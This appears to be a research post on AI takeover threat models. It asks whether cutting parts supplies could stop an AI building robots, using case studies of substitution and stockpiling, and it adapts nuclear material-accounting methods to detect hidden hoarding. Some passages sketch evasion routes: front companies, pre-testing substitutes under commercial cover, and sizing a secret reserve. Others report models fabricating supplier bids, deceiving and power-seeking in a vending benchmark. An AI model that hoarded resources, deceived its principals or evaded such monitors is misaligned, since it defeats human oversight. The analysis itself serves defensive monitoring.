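Economists describe how easily a producer can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, ψ. At zero the producer follows a fixed recipe, so half the motors means half the robots. Higher values mean that more of something else can make up for what is missing. If an input normally accounts for a share *µ* of costs and its supply falls to a fraction *m* of normal, while everything else stays the same, the production function in the study gives

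output = [(1 − *µ*) + *µ* × *m*^((ψ−1)/ψ)]^(ψ/(ψ−1))

as a fraction of normal output. Inputs from Japan made up about 22% of the subsidiaries' costs. The table applies the formula to an input of that size.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with half the input | Output with none of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 0% |
| 1 | 86% | 0% |
| 2 | 88% | 61% |

A partial cut can do very little damage even where a complete one would stop production. The Japanese-owned subsidiaries behaved much as if they couldn't substitute one input for another at all, which is an elasticity of zero. In a more detailed model, Boehm and colleagues put the elasticity between Japanese and other materials at 0.2, and between all materials and the firm's labour and equipment at 0.03. For firms that bought parts from Japan but weren't Japanese-owned, the elasticity between materials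 was 0.4 to 0.6.

These low figures apply to a disruption of about six months. The subsidiaries bought most of their imported parts from within their own corporate groups, so the parts were probably specialised. They also knew their suppliers were trying to reopen, so they had little reason to redesign a car around a substitute that might arrive after the original part was available again. An AI that expected the cut to be permanent would start looking for substitutes at once.

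### Inside Japan

Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced the effects of the same earthquake through Japan's economy. They had records from a credit-reporting agency on about half of all Japanese firms, including the names of each firm's suppliers and customers. They located the firms on a map of the damage, then compared the sales of firms one or two supply links from a damaged firm with the sales of firms further away in the network.

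In the following year, sales growth was 3.8 percentage points lower at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and 2.8 points lower at those firms' customers. The damage also spread to suppliers, because firms that had stopped producing bought less. Growth was 3.1 points lower at firms that sold to the disaster area and 2.1 points lower at those firms' own suppliers.

A loss of 3.8% of a year's sales equals about two weeks of business. That average could come from a few firms with long stoppages and many that lost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how soon any one factory closed. But it does show that a disruption weakens only gradually as it moves along the supply chain.

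The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points. On its own, that would have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster lowered it by 0.47 points. In a version of their model with no trade between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the fall was 0.21 points.

Over this longer period, firms found it easier to replace lost supplies. Carvalho and colleagues estimate an elasticity between different suppliers' inputs of slightly more than 1, compared with 0.2 for the American subsidiaries over six months. The two studies cover different firms, so time may not explain the whole difference. But Carvalho and colleagues' earlier, 2014 version of the Japanese study found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to form new trading links.

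If people ordered a stop to chip deliveries to an AI's robot factories, the makers of motors and batteries would lose a customer as well, even if the order left them free to sell. Some of them would probably press the government to end the cut.

### Parts that only one firm makes

An earthquake damages many firms at once. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied smaller disruptions using about 30 years of hurricanes, floods and other major disasters in the United States. Listed American companies have to name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales, so Barrot and Sauvagnat could find companies with a supplier in a county hit by a disaster and compare those companies' sales growth with that of others.

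Customers' sales growth fell by two to three percentage points, although the supplier typically accounted for only about 2.5% of their production costs. Sales didn't rebound above normal afterwards, so customers never made up what they had lost. Customers lost $2.40 in sales for every dollar of sales that suppliers lost.

The effect was significant only when the supplier made something specific, such as a product without a standard market price or one protected by many patents. If the supplier made something more ordinary, its customers seem to have found it elsewhere. The customer's other suppliers also lost more business when the disrupted product was specific, although no disaster had hit them.

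Customers' sales growth fell most three to four quarters after the disaster, much later than at the Japanese subsidiaries. Sales can lag behind production while a company sells its finished stock, and a supplier's headquarters may be far from its damaged plant, so these dates don't reliably show when assembly lines stopped. Writing for VoxEU, Barrot and Sauvagnat suggest the results plausibly apply to strikes too. A strike is closer to a cut than a hurricane is, because the plant is intact and supply stops because people choose to stop it.

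### Germany's ball bearings

Almost every vehicle, aircraft and machine tool needs bearings, and in 1943 about half of Germany's came from plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. American planners hoped that destroying those plants would halt arms production. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945), based on captured records and interviews with German officials, reports that after a raid on 17 August, Schweinfurt's bearing production in September fell to 35% of its level before the raid. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost so many bombers to German fighters and anti-aircraft guns that they did not return for four months.

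*The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2010) cites the memoirs of Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister. Speer wrote that the August raid cut bearing production by 38% and that there were stocks for only six to eight weeks. The article puts Schweinfurt's share of national output at nearly two thirds instead of half. A fall to 35% of earlier output at Schweinfurt would have reduced national production by 33% if its share was half, and by 43% if it was two thirds, so Speer's 38% is plausible.

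His stock figure helps explain why the factories kept working. If Germany had lost 38% of its normal supply for the whole six months between the August raid and the next attack in February 1944, the shortfall would have been about ten weeks of normal use. Stocks could have covered six to eight of those weeks, leaving only a few weeks' worth to find from repairs, imports and economies. This estimate ignores any extra loss after the October raid and any recovery between raids.

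Hitler's government put one official in charge of the recovery, with unlimited power to requisition workers and materials. The bombs had wrecked buildings but done much less harm to the machine tools inside, so managers could move the tools and spread production over many sites. Engineers redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing wherever they could, and American intelligence reported that German buyers were looking for bearings in Sweden. Bearing output was back to its old level by autumn 1944. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the raids had any measurable effect on essential war production.

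Speer agreed that no tank or aircraft went unbuilt for lack of bearings, but he thought the Allies could have succeeded if they had kept attacking. He was defending his own record, and the article appeared in the magazine of an association that supports the US Air Force. Still, the stock figures support his view. With no recovery, a steady 38% loss would have used up six to eight weeks of stock in about 16 to 21 weeks.

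### Synthetic fuel

Sustained attacks on German fuel plants in 1944 cut production so far that the armed forces used up nearly all their stocks within six months. Most of the fuel came from a few plants that made it from coal, and they were too large and complex to break up and scatter as the bearing plants had been. They were producing 310,000 tonnes a month when the attacks began in May, but only 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September.

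German repair crews worked quickly. As many as 350,000 people repaired plants, rebuilt them or dug new ones underground. The largest plant, at Leuna, was partly working again about ten days after the first raid and two days after a later one. But it was attacked 22 times, and over that period it averaged 9% of its capacity.

The damage then spread to other products. One large rubber plant had to stop because it got its hydrogen from Leuna. The fuel plants were also the largest source of nitrogen for explosives and fertiliser, and nitrogen output dropped from about 75,000 tonnes a month to 20,000. Germany kept making ammunition for a time by taking nitrogen from farms, which had received 54% of the supply. By the end of 1944 there was little left to take, and munitions workers were filling shells partly with rock salt.

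Aircraft factories had meanwhile increased their output. The German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, even though bombers had hit every known aircraft plant. Judged by aircraft output alone, the campaign would have seemed to be failing in 1944. But the air force had too little fuel to train pilots properly, and in January 1945 Germany stopped making almost all aircraft except jets because petrol was short. In February and March, the army massed 1,200 tanks on the Vistula and lost them because they had no fuel to move.

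### Olson on essential goods

In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963), the economist Mancur Olson concluded that no particular good is so essential that losing some of it must bring defeat. He studied how Britain coped when its enemies cut into its food imports in the Napoleonic Wars and both world wars. Britain never lost all its food, and it coped by ploughing up pasture to grow grain, putting more of each grain into the flour, and changing what people ate. The harm from such a shortage is the loss of the good's least valuable uses, or the resources needed to replace it with something else. Olson thought planners often chose targets on the mistaken reasoning that if a country can't live without a good, blockading it will win the war.

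Bearings fit Olson's argument well, and so does nitrogen for as long as it could be taken from farms. Fuel fits less well. Germany had already spent years replacing imported oil with synthetic fuel, and once bombers had stopped the synthetic plants, it had no other substitute on a similar scale.

How far the argument applies to an AI depends on how much slack its factories have. Germany had not fully mobilised its economy. Much of its industry was still running a single shift, and civilians had plenty of goods that the state could divert. A robot factory has no farms or other civilian users to take parts from. It could build robots that are slower or have no hands, but a small, specialised producer would run out of such options sooner than a whole country would.

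### Russian weapons since 2022

Sanctions on Russia are a more recent test of substitution, and they cover electronics much like those in robots. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned sales to it of many chips and other parts with military uses. By that August, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, had found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, many of them American, in the 27 Russian military systems they examined.

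The ban didn't keep such goods out for long. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods important on the battlefield were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. Much of the trade had moved to sellers in China and other countries that hadn't joined the ban. In October 2025 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said that the 549 drones and missiles Russia had launched in one night contained more than 100,000 foreign parts, an average of nearly 190 each.

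Ukraine wants stricter sanctions, so it has a reason to stress the leaks, but years of large Russian attacks make it hard to believe that Russia was short of chips for long. These figures don't show how many weapons Russia would have built with free access to Western suppliers, or how much more it paid. As with its airliners, Russia mostly kept going by finding other sellers, so its case is weak evidence about what would happen if nearly every government enforced a cut.

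### What faster engineering would change

A very capable AI would adapt faster than wartime Germany or a carmaker, but only part of the work would speed up. Suppose finding and introducing a substitute takes *E* months of engineering and *P* months of physical work, such as machining, shipping and endurance tests. If AI does the engineering *k* times as fast, the time to recover is

*E*/*k* + *P*.

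If a way round the cut took eight months of engineering and four months of physical work, people would need a year. An AI that did the engineering ten times as fast would need 4.8 months, and greater intelligence could not reduce the total below the four months of physical work. A factory with three months of stock would be idle for 1.8 months with the AI and nine months without it.

The gain is largest for specific parts. Running out of a custom motor or sensor stops a factory because nobody has designed the product to work with anything else, and redesign is the kind of work an AI could do quickly. It could prepare several versions of a robot at once and test them on the factory floor. Such an AI would have found bearings easier to replace than fuel, because other types of bearing already existed.

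Faster engineering helps less against a broad cut than against the loss of a single supplier. When one supplier fails, there is usually another, and an AI could find it within hours. It might also be good at setting up front companies, as Russia's suppliers did. But if every maker of precision gears refuses to sell and governments check who receives the gears, the AI has to build its own gear plant, and most of the time goes into construction and learning to run the machines.

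Advance warning could help an AI even if it were no faster than human engineers at finding substitutes. Japan's customers had no time to prepare for the earthquake, whereas Denso had expected trouble over Nexperia's chips and replaced nearly all of them within weeks. An AI planning a hostile move would know roughly when to expect a cut, so it could test substitute parts for months beforehand, using the same commercial excuse as it would for stockpiling openly.

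Finding workarounds quickly helps an AI much less if people can respond to each one. An AI might switch to a new sensor within a week, and people might add that sensor to the list a week later. At Leuna, repair crews sometimes restored production within days, but the plant still made very little fuel.

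## How large a reserve could be built beforehand

An AI that expected its supplies to be cut could stockpile parts and put off the search for substitutes. Suppose it wanted to build 100,000 humanoid robots without further deliveries. The hypothetical robot factory makes 100 a day, so parts for 100,000 would keep it running for 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

### Parts for 100,000 humanoids

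Denain and Rivière use figures of six planetary and four cycloidal reducers per humanoid. At that rate, the AI would need 600,000 planetary and 400,000 cycloidal reducers for 100,000 humanoids, which is 20% of the world's annual output of each type. The table gives the shares for other parts, assuming that world output stays at today's level.

| Part | Share of yearly world output if bought in one year | Over two years | Over five years |
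|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Cycloidal reducers | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Strain-wave gears | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| High-resolution encoders | 8% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Planetary roller screws | 6.7% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Servo motors | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Batteries | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.002% |

The battery figures assume 2 kWh per robot. The American robot maker Figure reports in *F.03 Battery Development* that its third model has a 2.3 kWh battery. At that size, the share would still be about 0.01%.

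The AI might not be able to buy everything in one year. McKinsey says that suppliers of many of the most expensive humanoid parts are only beginning large-scale production, so they may not have a fifth of their output to spare. If the AI spread its purchases over five years, it would need only 4% of the world's reducers each year. If reducer output quadruples by 2030, which Denain and Rivière consider a reasonable minimum, the same yearly order would be 1% of that year's output.

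The factory's own suppliers would see a larger change. The factory buys 219,000 planetary reducers a year for normal production. It would have to order nearly four times as many to build the reserve in one year, or 55% more each year to build it over five years.

A plan to expand could explain either order. The robot maker 1X intends to make 100,000 of its NEO humanoids by 2027, according to *First US Integrated Humanoid Robot Factory To Build 100,000 NEO Robots*.

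### How quickly factories would use it up

The same reserve could last years or days, depending on how many robots the factory makes and how fast it is growing. The growth column below uses the earlier formula for a growing factory and assumes output doubles every year, roughly the rate Binder calculates for a fully automated economy.

| Factory | Robots a year at the time of the cut | At steady output | If output doubles every year |
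|---|---|---|---|
| Figure's first production line, as planned | 12,000 | 8.3 years | 2.8 years |
| The invented factory | 36,500 | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| A larger factory | 100,000 | 1 year | 9 months |
| The factories in *AI 2027* | 12 million | 3 days | 3 days |

The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025) gives the planned capacity of Figure's line. Figure has since reported that it increased production from one robot a day to one an hour in under 120 days. A stockpile of parts for 240 robots would have lasted eight months at the old rate and ten days at the new one.

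A reserve collected slowly therefore covers less time if production grows quickly. If the invented factory spent five years collecting its reserve and doubled its output every year, it would be making 3,200 robots a day by the end. The parts for 100,000 robots would then last a month. To last 1,000 days at that rate, the reserve would need parts for 3.2 million robots, including more planetary reducers than the world would make in six years at today's rate.

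An AI that needed only 100,000 robots wouldn't have to make its reserve keep pace with the factory.

### Money, space and ageing

Robot prices give a rough idea of what the parts would cost. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500 and that Tesla is reportedly aiming to sell the full-size Optimus for $20,000. At $20,000 a set, parts for 100,000 robots would cost $2 billion. That estimate may be too high, since a robot's price also covers assembly, or too low if Tesla misses its target.

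At the same price, the invented factory would earn $730 million a year from sales. It would have to tie up nearly three years' revenue in parts it did not yet need. At an assumed interest rate of 8%, borrowing that money would cost $160 million a year. A very large company could afford that, but a robot maker of this size would probably need investors, who would want to know what the money was for.

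The AI could save money by storing only the parts it expected to be unable to buy later, but one wrong guess could leave the rest of the reserve useless. Batteries would be cheap to include, whatever else it stored. At roughly $110 per kWh, an industry average quoted by the website Live in the Future, 200,000 kWh would cost $22 million, or about 1% of the total.

Space is a smaller problem. Assuming the parts for one robot weigh 60 kilograms and take up 0.3 cubic metres when packed, the whole reserve would weigh 6,000 tonnes and fill about 450 forty-foot shipping containers. Stacked six metres high, with an equal area for aisles, it would need about 10,000 square metres, about the size of an ordinary distribution warehouse. The batteries would need fire protection and would lose a few per cent of their capacity each year.

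The factory could slow the ageing of its stock by using the oldest parts first and storing new deliveries. With 1,000 days of cover, each part would still sit in storage for nearly three years, and designs can change a lot in that time. Figure says its third-generation battery costs 78% less than the previous one. If so, anyone who had stored the older packs paid about four and a half times what the newer ones cost.

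An AI that only needed working robots might accept old ones, but the parts would still have to fit together. If a factory changed its robots' elbow joint, it would have to either replace the stored gears for that joint or keep the tools and software for the old design and go back to it after supplies were cut.

### Huawei's reserve of chips

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, is the best-known recent example of a company preparing for a supply cut. The United States restricted American sales to it in May 2019, and a year later moved to stop chipmakers abroad from using American technology to make its chips.

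Accounts differ on when Huawei began to prepare. Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?*, which relies on the Nikkei Asian Review, says Huawei started stockpiling at the end of 2018, after Canadian police arrested its chief financial officer. The headline of the South China Morning Post's *Huawei’s day of reckoning arrives* implies a start in mid-2018. *Backfire*, a 2025 report by the American technology policy think tank ITIF, says Huawei spent more than six years preparing to replace suppliers, which is broader than storing chips.

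Outsiders were looking for Huawei's stockpile early on. A post for the Council on Foreign Relations discussed whether it could explain why China's trade surplus had fallen more than expected in 2018. The post cited reports that Huawei had stored between three months' and a year's worth of chips, and an analyst's estimate that the company normally bought 8 to 9% of the world's semiconductors. At that rate, an extra half-year's stock would equal about 4% of a year's world demand. Outsiders could tell that something unusual was happening, but their estimates of the stockpile's size differed by a factor of four.

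By May 2020 Huawei had one and a half to two years' supply of Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips, according to sources cited in CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). It had also been stockpiling the Tiangang, a chip it designed and used in 5G base stations. TSMC increased production of the Tiangang in late 2019 and shipped more than two million before the American deadline in September 2020. That was enough to supply Chinese phone networks through at least 2021, 15 months or more after the deadline, according to TechCentral's *Huawei outhustles Trump by stockpiling 5G chips* (2020).

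The American government announced the new rule in May 2020, about four months before it took effect, so Huawei had time to take deliveries. An AI would benefit from a similar delay, though people who feared a takeover would presumably try not to allow one.

### What the reserve did for Huawei

Huawei's reserve protected some of its products much better than others. At the end of March 2021, its rotating chairman, Ken Hu, said the company had spent a lot of cash building up two years' worth of stock and had enough for its corporate customers (Cha, *Despite Semiconductor Chip Supply Shortage... Chinese Huawei "Stockpiled Enough for 2 Years"*). On the same day, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2021) estimated that the chip stockpile would run out that quarter or the next.

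Both could be right if they had different chips in mind. Hu was talking about corporate customers, who buy network equipment. The analyst's estimate probably concerned phones, since the article says Huawei had stretched its supply by selling its budget phone brand, Honor. If so, the phone chips lasted about nine months after the deadline, and the base station chips lasted much longer. Making phones uses up chips far faster than making base stations does, so it is harder to store several years' worth.

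Huawei's revenue had already fallen by 11% in the last quarter of 2020. MITRE's *Battle Damage Assessment of U.S. Actions Toward Huawei (2019-2020)* (2022) found that revenue shrank over 2021 as a whole, after years of rapid growth. The company survived, but the reserve wasn't enough for it to carry on as before. Falling sales are only a rough measure of the shortage, because Huawei also lost access to some foreign markets and to Google's software.

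TechSpot's *Huawei has spent billions on a two-year stockpile of American chips* reports that Huawei bought much of its reserve through retailers and other third parties. It paid higher prices, got no technical support and couldn't return faulty parts. Many of the server processors were probably already out of date, since newer ones had twice as many cores.

Outsiders knew the reserve existed but not exactly what was in it. Huawei didn't disclose how much of it consisted of the advanced programmable chips its 5G equipment needed, which is the number that matters most to people planning a cut. An analyst told Caixin Global (2020) that the 5G business would be in trouble once those chips were gone.

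Huawei seems to have stockpiled again since. According to TrendForce, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS cites sources saying that Huawei believed it had enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need, for a year of production. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024, and CSIS suspects that Huawei bought much of its stock from Samsung before then, possibly through shell companies. If so, Huawei kept the size of its purchases quiet at the time, but it became known later.

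### Chip machines and national stockpiles

Chinese chipmakers have also bought manufacturing machines ahead of export controls. Customers in China accounted for 14% of ASML's machine sales in 2022 and 46% in the third quarter of 2023, shortly before new Dutch licensing rules took full effect. The increase was visible in ASML's published results. Some of it came from older orders that ASML could finally fill, so the figures overstate the rush to buy. A reserve of these machines can't be measured in months of cover, because production doesn't use them up.

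Governments have held reserves of metals for much longer. Japan began stockpiling rare metals in 1983 and for decades aimed to hold enough for 60 days of national consumption, with the state holding 42 days' worth and companies 18. In 2020 it raised the target for some metals to about 180 days. The United States passed its main stockpiling law in 1946 and at first planned for a five-year war, but was still well short of its targets when the Korean War began in 1950. These programmes are public, although governments often keep secret how much of a particular metal they hold.

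| Reserve | Cover | Time to build | What outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, chips in general, 2018 | 3–12 months | Probably under a year | That it existed, but not how large it was |
| Huawei, Intel and Xilinx chips, 2020 | 18–24 months | About 18 months | Press reports gave a figure within two weeks of the new American rule |
| Huawei, 5G chips, 2020 | At least 15 months | Under a year | Press reports gave a figure a month after the deadline |
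| Huawei, high-bandwidth memory | 12 months | Unknown | Unnamed sources disclosed it later |
| Japan, rare metals | 2–6 months (targets) | Years to decades | The targets, but not the amount of each metal |

A determined buyer can therefore stockpile enough of particular parts to last a year or two in 18 months or less. None of these cases shows that it can do so for every part at once. Huawei and Japan also had sellers glad to supply them, and neither had to hide what the stock was for. Perhaps most importantly, Huawei had thousands of experienced staff to work out what it would need, and it isn't clear that today's AI systems could do that job.

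### AI agents as shopkeepers

The most useful evidence on AI purchasing comes from small experiments by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. In April 2026 it opened a real shop in the city and put Luna, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude model, in charge. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that the lab signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave the agent a debit card and told it to make a profit.

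Luna chose the stock, set prices, hired contractors and interviewed applicants for jobs. After about five months the shop had taken in around $20,000 and had just over $60,000 of its budget left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The newsletter LobsterBlog gives a balance of $61,186. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* says that the shop was down $62,000, but that figure may be the balance rather than the loss.

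Even the balance overstates how well the shop is doing. It implies that Luna spent about $59,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and etailment puts the cost of running the AI at about $20,000. That would leave $1,500 for all the stock and three employees' wages, so Andon Labs must be paying some of these bills separately.

Luna's buying was poor too. The Star reports that the agent "cannot stop ordering candles". It also charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, according to etailment. Another of the lab's agents, running a café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the baristas put its strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

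Large companies have had trouble with stock too. Starbucks dropped an AI system for counting inventory after nine months because it was inaccurate (Rogelberg, 2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*). Miscounts would matter more in a reserve of robot parts than in a café, because they could stop production.

Memory may be a more serious weakness than bad judgement. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff, lost track of it, and let an employee arrive late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissal only after the lab asked it to search its memory for the policy. An agent building a reserve would have to follow a much more complicated plan for years. In her January 2026 post, Cotra also listed long-term memory among the things AI agents still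 did worse than people, and said that Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't manage a profitable vending machine.

### Getting better at buying

AI agents are improving at this work, though. Anthropic and Andon Labs began in 2025 with a small shop in Anthropic's office, where an agent called Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) says newer models and better tools later eliminated most of the loss-making weeks. One of the most effective changes was making the agent follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent still needed a lot of human help.

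Simulations show a similar trend. In Vending-Bench 2, another test by Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with delayed deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with just over $8,000 in February 2026, according to Futurism. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that by the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had set a record average of $11,182 in the solo version of the test. When it competed against other models, it made about $7,000, slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechFeed.

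Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites the lab's estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the same year. Opus 5 made 18% of that. The human figure is only an estimate, and a vending machine business is far simpler than a robot factory. But the score rose by almost 40% in about six months, so the example of Luna's candles is not a lasting reason for reassurance.

### How much agents may spend

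The experiments give the AI very different amounts of freedom. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius had no way to make payments, so a person had to check every purchase. An agent running a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per order, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It ended more than $1,000 in debt. Luna has a much larger budget of $100,000, but a monitoring system alerts the lab when Luna breaks its instructions.

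In a different experiment, Anthropic let agents buy and sell its employees' belongings on their behalf in a closed market. The employees had agreed to take part, and the agents did not ask them to approve each deal.

All of these limits are tiny compared with the cost of a robot reserve. At $20,000 a set, Luna's whole budget would buy parts for five robots, while the example requires 100,000 sets. A few experiments are a weak guide to what a large factory would allow, and manufacturers rarely publish how much their purchasing software may spend without approval. A factory might let an AI place routine orders for thousands of cheap parts but require a manager's signature for expensive ones. The AI could then stockpile position sensors far more easily than motors.

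A second AI would be a poor substitute for the manager. In Project Vend, Anthropic added an AI chief executive that was supposed to approve Claudius's financial decisions. The chief executive granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

### Buying for its own ends

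None of the surplus stock in these experiments is known to be a reserve that an AI built for itself. Luna was told to turn a profit, and the extra candles look like mistakes because they didn't serve that or any other known purpose. An AI that stored six months' worth of motors because its owners asked it to would be following instructions, even if the motors later helped it outlast a cut in supplies.

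A reserve would count as serving the AI's own ends only if the AI bought things that neither its instructions nor its assigned goal called for, and planned to use them. The evidence would be stronger if it kept buying after its owners told it to stop, or lied about what the stock was for. No case like this appears to be documented.

AI models have been dishonest in business simulations. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids in the test where it set its record. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) says that three earlier Claude models engaged in deception and "power seeking", while Opus 4.8 did neither in the runs the lab examined, though it still joined price cartels. But models in the test are told to maximise their bank balance, and these tricks helped them do it. It is worrying that a model may deceive suppliers to reach a goal people gave it, but this doesn't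 show that it has a secret goal.

A test like this could also miss a model that did hoard. The score counts only money at the end of the year, so stock that a model buys and never sells lowers its result. A model deliberately stockpiling goods would get the same low score as one that was bad at running a shop. To tell them apart, researchers would have to read the model's messages and reasoning and check whether the surplus fitted any plan.

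Present agents seem unlikely to carry out such a plan unprompted. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says agents still often fail to act until told to. The companies that use them are trying to fix that, because an agent that waits for instructions isn't much use as a manager.

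## How hidden accumulation could be detected

If an AI agent started hoarding motors, the factory's delivery notes and stock records would probably already contain the evidence. Cotra suggests watching for signs that an AI is becoming more self-sufficient, but she doesn't say what a monitor should measure. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades, checking that plutonium and uranium have not gone missing from civilian plants. Their methods show how much a monitor could learn by counting parts.

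### Checking stock against deliveries

What a plant had at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what it used or sent away, should equal what it has at the end. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, calls any difference "material unaccounted for":

missing = opening stock + receipts − use and shipments − closing stock.

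Suppose the invented robot factory starts a month with 14,000 position sensors, receives 66,000, and fits 60,000 into 3,000 robots. It should end the month with 20,000. If a count finds only 14,000, 6,000 sensors are missing, enough for 300 robots.

If the count does find 20,000, nothing is missing, but the warehouse now has ten days of cover instead of seven. A monitor looking for a reserve should therefore check both whether the records balance and whether the stock is growing. Nuclear inspectors worry mostly about missing material, but for robot parts, a visibly growing stock may matter just as much.

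### The smallest loss a count can reveal

According to the IAEA, counts of separate items such as fuel rods should match the records exactly, and any difference calls for an investigation. Measured amounts of liquids and powders almost never match, because every measurement is slightly wrong. Sensors can be counted like fuel rods, but factory records also contain errors, because workers break parts or return faulty ones and forget to record it.

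Suppose these errors have a standard deviation of 1% of the sensors used, or 600 a month. The monitor sets an alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, so that an honest factory sets it off only 5% of the time. For a real loss to set it off 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The smallest loss that the monitor can reliably detect is therefore

*L* = 3.29 × *σ* × *A*,

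where *A* is the amount used between counts and *σ* is the error as a fraction of *A*. For the sensors this gives 3.29 × 0.01 × 60,000, or about 2,000, which is one day's use. The 6,000 missing sensors would easily set off the alarm.

Adding up the differences over a year helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel out. The standard deviation for 12 months is then 600 × √12, or about 2,080, and the monitor could detect a total loss of about 6,800 sensors. But if the same mistake recurs every month, such as a parts list with the wrong number of sensors per robot, the errors add up and the detection limit rises to about 24,000 sensors, or 12 days of production. Correcting the parts list would therefore improve detection more than counting more often.

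The same formula gives discouraging results for large nuclear plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) reports a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was designed to separate plutonium from spent fuel. With a 1% error and one full count a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about 30 bombs. Much smaller losses should be detectable at a robot factory, since its staff can count gears one by one.

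### How nuclear inspectors set a deadline

Inspectors also have to decide how much missing material matters and how soon they need to know about it. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. Estimates of this time assume that all the necessary workshops exist and that someone has already tested the process. They leave out transport and final assembly.

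The table combines the agency's quantities and conversion times with the detection goals that Lyman describes.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure plutonium compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

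The one-month goal for detection only loosely matches the time a country would need to make the parts of a bomb. A country with plutonium metal could finish them about three weeks before the month was up. Inspectors may also allow more time in countries where they have found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

People have sometimes fallen far short of these goals. By 1994, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the measurements weren't accurate enough to rule out a diversion. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and took until November 1996 to get the figure below 10 kilograms.

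At the British plant Thorp, a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium for eight months before anyone noticed. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, considers this a failure of material accounting, and it did miss a one-month goal for detection. But staff who compared shipments with receipts noticed the problem before the safety instruments, several of which weren't working, detected it.

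### A significant quantity of gears

For robots, a monitor could start with the number of machines that would be dangerous and calculate how many parts they would need. If that number is 10,000 humanoids, and each uses six planetary reducers and 20 sensors, the significant quantities are 60,000 reducers and 200,000 sensors.

The conversion time is how long the factory needs to turn those parts into robots. At 100 robots a day it is 100 days, but a factory ten times as large would take ten. The monitor also has to find the stock before it reaches the significant quantity, and the time it has to do so depends on how fast the stock is growing. The invented factory uses 600 planetary reducers a day.

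| Deliveries above normal use | Extra reducers a day | Time to reach 60,000 | Largest extra stock before a monthly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 2.7 years | 1,800 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 days | 9,000 |
| 100% | 600 | 100 days | 18,000 |

A yearly count would catch the slowest build-up in time but would come far too late for the fastest. Monthly checks would detect even a doubling of deliveries before the stock was a third of the way to 60,000, leaving 70 days to investigate.

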